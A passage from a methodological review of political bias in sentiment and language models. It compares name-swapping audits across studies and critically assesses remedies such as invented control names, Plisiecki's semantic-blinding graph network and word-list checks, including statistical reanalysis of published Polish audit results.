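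| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2025 | Six languages | Seven language models | 1,319 names in 450 news sentences | Sentiment toward the person | Entropy; average label | Left above right; extremes usually low |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026 | English, Russian, Chinese | 16 open models | 984 names in artificial sentences | Four political judgments | Standardised gap, *d* = 0.96 | Left and centre above right |
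| Choczyńska | Polish | GPT-4o-mini | Parties in economic headlines | Sentiment, −5 to +5 | Difference in scores | No left–right gap; ruling party more extreme |
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers | German | Four language models | Party labels on 200 statements | Stance on immigration | +13.9 and +17.2 percentage points | Greens more positive, FPÖ more negative |
| Kumar and colleagues | English | Six language models | Pairs of sentences | Choice of the more plausible | Bias rates of 98.3% and 96.8% | Democrats favoured; India mixed |
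| Abramski and colleagues | English | Three language models, and people | *Democrat* and *republican* | Links to eight emotions | Effect size | Differs by model |
| Lerner and Yvon | 37 languages | Ten language models | Manifestos and speeches | Predictability | Perplexity; rank points | Nationalist manifestos hardest to predict |

The bias rate of 98.3%, the R² of 0.52 and the change of 13.9 percentage points measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared. For example, a model might score every left-wing politician exactly 0.1 points above every right-wing one on a 100-point scale. Party would then explain all of the variation, so R² would be 1. If researchers turned the scores into three labels, hardly any label would change, so the entropy and the gap in percentage points would be close to zero. If they forced the model to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing politician,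 it would always answer, and Kumar and colleagues would report a bias rate of 100%.

If a model's labels instead change constantly with the name but have no relation to party, entropy is high, R² is near chance level, and the bias rate is again 100%.

Converting the results to one scale would make them only slightly more comparable. If "negative" counts as −1 and "positive" as +1, the Greens' and FPÖ's labels in the Austrian experiment are 0.58 apart, or 29 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.3 points between Civic Coalition and the United Right in charged sentences. But the Austrian figure reflects a speaker's assumed position on immigration, while the Polish one reflects the valence of a text, so the larger gap doesn't mean that the language models are more prejudiced.

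Both name-swapping studies by Elbouanani and colleagues found lower scores for right-wing politicians, as did the American half of the Enkrypt AI study. The Austrian experiment and the prediction study also found different results for the radical right, but neither measured whether models judge it unfavourably. Neither Polish study found a clear left–right pattern, and the word associations vary in direction between models. The evidence for a tilt to the left is therefore strongest for prominent politicians and prompted language models, and much weaker for sentiment models in general.

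The results are more consistent in showing that names and labels matter most when the text contains few other cues. The Austrian party labels had the most influence on otherwise neutral statements, just as names had less effect in charged sentences and toxic comments.

Several of these studies tested the same or closely related models. Four used GPT-4o or its smaller version, and at least four used models from the Llama 3 family. When two such studies agree, they may be detecting the same associations in the same models, which is weaker support than agreement between independent models would give.

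## Ways to reduce the bias, and how the same test judges them

A researcher who suspects that a sentiment model reacts to politicians' names can change the texts, change the model, or check the results with another method. Elbouanani and colleagues changed the texts by replacing real names with invented ones. Plisiecki built a model whose final network receives no words. The Polish audit recommends checking results with word lists. Researchers can test a remedy by swapping names again, but a useless model would also pass, so any loss of accuracy matters as much as the fall in bias.

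### Invented names in place of real ones

Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a control name for each of their 1,319 politicians from only the politician's country of origin, birth year and gender. They told GPT-4 to avoid real names and listed the names it had already produced so that it wouldn't repeat them.

With these names in the 450 news sentences, the models' labels varied less from name to name, and accuracy rose slightly for most combinations of model and language. The article shows both changes only in a graph. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by the researchers' own institute, reports that bias was halved with no effect on performance. This probably refers to the inconsistency, since Elbouanani and colleagues write that the gaps between political alignments largely disappeared.

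The scores of individual names also moved much closer together. Averaged across the models, the invented names scored between −0.057 and +0.036, whereas Donald Trump, for example, scored −0.23 and Giovanni Falcone +0.14.

The lower scores for Russian and other non-Western names remain a problem when comparing Russian politicians with French ones, but they hardly matter when comparing two Polish parties if all the control names are Polish. Another invented name with a political association is János Sárközi, which tied for the lowest score and has almost the same surname as Nicolas Sarkozy. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest screening the names for such associations, and searching for each name online would catch many of them.

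### The same names for every party

The experiment needed a different control name for each politician because it was also meant to separate the effect of politics from the effects of gender and nationality. A researcher who only wants to compare parties can replace every politician's name with the same one. If posts about Donald Tusk and posts about Jarosław Kaczyński both refer to "Jan Kowalski" instead, any constant amount that the name adds to their scores cancels out when the parties are compared.

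This doesn't remove the name's influence entirely, because a name can raise the score of one text and lower that of another. Averaging over several names reduces this effect:

score of a text = (1/K) × (sum of its scores with each of K control names)

Suppose that changing the name shifts a text's score with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what Prabhakaran and colleagues found for famous names in real comments. If the shifts are unrelated, averaging the scores over 16 names reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, but requires running the model 16 times. For a language model that returns only labels, averaging also gives a finer score. A text labeled neutral with 12 names and negative with the other four gets −0.25.

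The list of names should be the same for every party. In Polish, the list needs separate names for men and women, so gender bias could still affect the comparison. Each name also needs the right case ending.

Replacing the name of every man in the sample with Jan Kowalski makes their test sentences identical, so the party gaps among men are exactly zero however biased the model is. A name-swapping audit therefore can't show whether this remedy works well. Only a test on real texts can show whether the scores are still accurate.

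### When the name matters to the meaning

The small gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Elbouanani and colleagues kept only sentences they judged suitable for almost any politician, which excluded many of the cases where the name matters most. They also compared the results with those for sentences containing the names of 1,319 real politicians, nearly all of whom the journalist hadn't been writing about. In an ordinary article, the name is the right one and may help the model interpret the text. The experiment shows that an invented name does no more harm than a wrong real name, but it doesn't show whether an invented name does more harm than the right one.

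Some texts, such as "he is like Hitler", lose their meaning without the name. Software that replaces names would have to leave such names in place and also handle nicknames and words such as "Trumpism".

Replacing a politician's name may not hide who they are. "US President Peter Hall" is false, and the title still identifies whoever is in office. The researcher could also remove titles and party names, but each removal takes away more of the context that a reader would use. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge this loss but don't measure it.

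For a general collection of political posts, the loss is probably small. Fewer than 6% of the texts in the Polish training data mentioned any of the 24 politicians in the audit, so replacing their names would leave more than 94% of the scores unchanged. A study of attitudes towards those politicians would use almost only texts that name them, so accuracy would need to be checked separately on those texts.

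### A network that receives no words

Plisiecki and colleagues warn that a model could also learn its annotators' feelings about ideas such as democracy or anarchism, which control names would not remove. Several other remedies also require developers to decide first which bias to remove. These include training a model on pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention, and deleting information about gender from the model's internal calculations.

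Plisiecki (2026) tries to avoid that decision by hiding the words themselves. The three-stage method is described in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, the published version of the follow-up study.

In the first stage, a separate model scores each word for valence and arousal. It learned from people's ratings of single words and can estimate scores for words nobody has rated. According to Plisiecki, its valence scores for Polish words correlated at 0.93 with human ratings. The model skips negations, punctuation and very common words such as "and".

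In the second stage, a program called spaCy works out the grammar. In "I do not feel well", it links "I" to "feel" as the subject, "well" to "feel" as a modifier and "not" to "feel" as a negation. The result is a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each point stands for a word and holds its emotion scores, part of speech and position in the sentence, but not the word itself. An extra point for each sentence is linked to all its words and starts without emotion scores.

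In the third stage, a neural network passes information along the links. The message from word *j* to word *i* is

mᵢⱼ = tanh(W[hⱼ; tᵢ; tⱼ; eᵢⱼ] + b) · hⱼ

Here hⱼ is a set of numbers calculated from word *j*'s emotion scores and position, tᵢ and tⱼ represent the two words' parts of speech, and eᵢⱼ represents the type of link. The network learns W and b during training. The tanh function gives values between −1 and 1, so a link can pass on a word's emotion, weaken it or reverse it. Each word then adds the messages it receives to its own numbers and sets any negative result to zero:

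new hᵢ = max(0, hᵢ + sum of messages to *i*)

Finally, the network gives each point a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a valence between 0 and 1.

If the annotators rated every post about Kaczyński 5 points too low, an ordinary model could learn to give lower ratings to posts containing his name. The final network in Plisiecki's model receives only the name's emotion scores, its position and the fact that it is a proper noun, all of which are similar for many other names. The network therefore can't single out Kaczyński, and most of the annotators' error acts as noise. The same applies to "democracy" or any other word, which is the method's main advantage over control names.

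The blinding isn't complete, because the first stage still scores a politician's name as a word. The annotators of the political posts can't influence that score, but it can reflect an everyday meaning of the surname or what the word-scoring model learned from general text before it was trained on the word ratings. Plisiecki acknowledges that word scores can be biased and recommends inspecting them and equalising them where necessary. A researcher could easily equalise the scores for politicians by giving every name the same one, but the published test doesn't include this step.

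### The cost in accuracy

Plisiecki compared the new model with the one from the audit, which is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The comparison also included VADER and a simple average of the word scores. The table gives each method's correlation with human ratings.

| Texts and rating | Transformer | Semantic blinding | Average of word scores | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
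| Polish political posts, valence | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 | – |
| Polish political posts, arousal | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.33 | – |
| English sentences, valence | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| English sentences, arousal | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 | – |

The transformer accounts for 77% of the variation in Polish valence ratings (the squared correlation), the blinded model for 52% and the word average for 32%. Semantic blinding recovers about half of the correlation that word averaging loses.

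Plisiecki calls the loss slight, partly because accuracy on a set of English Reddit comments fell by an average of only 5.7 percentage points. But accuracy is a lenient measure here, because each emotion is absent from most comments and a model gets credit whenever it correctly marks one as absent. The blinded model found 35% of the comments that expressed disgust, compared with 63% for the transformer.

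Some of the model's errors come from treating negation crudely. On a scale from 0 to 1, its English version gave "I am happy" 0.68 and "I am not happy" 0.43, which is reasonable. But it also gave "I am happy, and tall" 0.69 and "I am happy, and not tall" 0.43. The model seems to have learned to lower the valence of any short sentence that contains "not".

Lower accuracy can be acceptable when comparing parties, because a larger sample makes up for random errors but not for a party bias, and social media researchers often have more texts than they need. The number of texts needed to detect a given difference rises roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the blinded model needs (0.88/0.72)² ≈ 1.5 times as many texts as the transformer, and the word average needs about 2.4 times as many.

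This calculation assumes that the extra errors are unrelated to party, which is doubtful given the negation example. An opposition party may write "the government has not kept its promise" more often than a governing party does, so a model that mishandles "not" could misjudge one side's posts more than the other's. A name-swapping test would miss this because it uses the same sentences for every party.

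### The Polish audit repeated

Plisiecki ran the 24 politicians' names through the blinded model in the same three kinds of text and repeated the audit's regression, with United Right men as the reference group. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Charged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | 2.33 (6.61) | 1.44 (2.52) | 0.73 (1.71) |
| Konfederacja | 3.85 (8.67) | 0.83 (3.30) | 1.02 (2.24) |
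| Civic Coalition | 0.93 (3.66) | 0.18 (1.39) | 0.60 (0.94) |
| New Left | −3.75 (7.17) | −3.02 (2.73) | −1.14 (1.85) |
| Woman | 8.10 (9.74) | 3.19 (3.71) | 2.11 (2.52) |
| R² | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.103 |
| Permutation p-value | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.793 |

No coefficient is significant, and R² is far below the original 0.52 to 0.66.

These results are compatible with no bias, but also with considerable bias. For bare names, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Civic Coalition and the United Right runs from −6.8 to 8.7 points, which includes the original gap of 5.83. For charged sentences, it runs from −1.4 to 2.6, which includes the original 2.30. The interval for neutral sentences, −2.8 to 3.1, is the only one that excludes the original gap, which was 3.71.

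The clearest example is the gender coefficient for bare names, which fell only from 9.77 to 8.10 but is no longer significant because its standard error rose from 3.48 to 9.74. The published article acknowledges that the test could be missing a real effect, but argues that the remaining patterns are most likely spurious because New Left's coefficient changed sign and R² is so low.

A low R² can also mean that names affect the scores in ways unrelated to party. For bare names, the residual standard error, which measures the differences that party and gender don't explain, rose from 3.38 points to 6.69. It rose from 1.29 to 1.70 for charged sentences and fell from 5.21 to 2.75 for neutral ones. The blinded model's scores still depend on names, and for bare names they depend on the individual politician more than before. Such errors tend to cancel out across many politicians, but not in a study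 where most posts about one party mention Tusk and most posts about the other mention Kaczyński.

The article's text also mislabels some of the original results, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. It gives Civic Coalition's original coefficient as 5.83 for neutral sentences and 2.30 for bare names, but the table shows that 5.83 is for bare names and 2.30 is for charged sentences. The original coefficient for neutral sentences was 3.71, so a reader who relies on the text would compare the new model's 0.18 with the wrong figure. The text also assigns the gender coefficient of 9.77 to neutral sentences, when the table shows it is for bare names. The same mix-up appears in the 2024 preprint.

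### Two more tests that give one answer

Because the repeated regression was inconclusive, Plisiecki added two tests of whether the new model has less of the old model's bias. Let *B* be the old model's estimated effect of party and gender for a politician. For bare names, *B* is 0 for a United Right man and 5.83 for a Civic Coalition man. Suppose the new model's scores follow

new score = constant + *s* · *B* + noise

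If *s* is 1, the new model has kept the whole pattern of bias. If *s* is 0, none of that pattern is left.

One test subtracts *B* from the new scores and regresses the result on *B*:

new score − *B* = constant + (*s* − 1) · *B* + noise

The slope was −0.78, so *s* is 0.22. The other test regresses the difference between the two models' scores on *B*. Since *B* comes from a regression on the old scores, those scores have a slope of exactly 1 on it, and

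old score − new score = constant + (1 − *s*) · *B* + noise

This slope was 0.78, so *s* is again 0.22. (The article defines the difference as new minus old, but the published intercept of −8.18 fits only old minus new, because the two models' intercepts for bare names are 45.40 and 53.59.)

These two findings had to agree, because both estimate *s* from the same scores. Even their terms for the kind of text match to the last digit, apart from a minus sign that is probably a misprint. Plisiecki nonetheless presents them as separate findings that support each other, with permutation p-values of 0.012 and 0.028.

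The shared finding is still useful because the new model almost certainly has less of the old bias. The standard error of *s* is about 0.2, which makes a value of 1 very unlikely, though 0 and 0.5 are both plausible. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because both tests treat each politician's three scores as independent.

Plisiecki suggests that errors in estimating *B* could have kept the slope from reaching −1 even if no bias remained. Such errors normally pull the slope of the new scores on *B* towards zero, which would make the remaining bias look smaller than it is. Ordinary sampling error and some influence of the names that both models share are better explanations for the gap between 0.22 and zero.

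The published coefficients allow a rough calculation of *s* for each kind of text, using the approximate number of training texts that mention each group. The result is about 0.35 for bare names, 0.10 for neutral sentences and 0.21 for charged ones. The combined figure is 0.22, which matches the published result. It falls to about 0.14 without the two women, so part of the remaining bias is the doubtful gender effect. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the pruned model, which is the original model retrained without the texts that named the politicians. By this measure, semantic blinding removed more of the bias than pruning did, although the pruned model may also have kept more of the old model's random quirks.

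A pattern 22% as large as the old one means a gap between Civic Coalition and the United Right of about 1.3 points for bare names and 0.5 points in charged sentences. Less accurate models tend to give less extreme scores, which shrinks both real and false gaps. But the fall in correlation from 0.88 to 0.72 would explain an *s* of only about 0.8, so most of the reduction must have another cause.

### P-values that don't match

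The permutation p-values don't reliably show which remedy worked better. For charged sentences, the pruned and blinded models have nearly equal R² values (0.104 and 0.103), but their p-values are 0.202 and 0.793. An ordinary F-test gives about 0.86 for both, so the blinded model's value is more believable. For neutral sentences, the pruned model's published p-value is 0.101, even though its R² of 0.224 is slightly below the average expected from chance and an F-test gives a p-value of about 0.5. The pruned model's p-values might belong to a different calculation, but neither study explains the mismatch.

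### Word lists as a check

Plisiecki and colleagues originally called word lists "ideologically neutral" and the "only viable alternative" to trained models. They are more careful in the published audit, where they describe the lists as less likely to carry bias and easier to correct, but warn that they "should not by any means be assumed to be bias-free" and call the lists' loss of accuracy quite severe. Their main advice is to use a word list, where possible, to confirm results from a trained model.

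One reason for this advice is that people rate the words in a list one at a time, without seeing a post or a politician. Another is that anyone can look up a suspicious word and change its score, which is nearly impossible in a network with 124 million parameters.

The correlation of 0.57 comes from Plisiecki's "lexicon", not from a fixed list like this. The lexicon is the average of the word scores from the first stage of semantic blinding, which include estimates for words that nobody rated, politicians' names among them. A fixed list would leave out most surnames and many ordinary words, so its accuracy on Polish posts could be quite different. A fixed list can also contain a name by accident, as Hu and Liu's widely used English list does by counting "trump" as a positive word.

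If a trained model and a fixed word list both find that posts about one party are more negative, the model's associations with names are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the model may have reacted to the names or the list may have missed sarcasm and negation. Word lists also confuse tone with subject matter, so posts from a party that campaigns for better cancer care will score as negative even when they are hopeful. Word lists alone are too inaccurate to justify rejecting a better model's results.

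A more direct check is to score the same texts twice with the same model, once with the real names and once with control names. If the gap between two parties falls from 5 points to 3, the names accounted for the other 2 points, either through bias or because they carried some of the meaning. A word list can't isolate the effect of names because it differs from the trained model in other ways too. It is more useful for checking biases about ideas and groups, which the text still mentions after the names are gone.

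Neither check shows which score is right, so a study that depends on a small gap also needs human ratings of texts from each party. With 500 texts per party and errors like those of the Polish transformer, the difference between the two parties' average errors would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, small enough to detect a false gap of 2.3 points about four times in five. Five ratings per text would cost around $240 at the price the Polish researchers paid. The raters should read the texts with control names, because their own reactions to the politicians could otherwise introduce the bias that the study is trying to measure.
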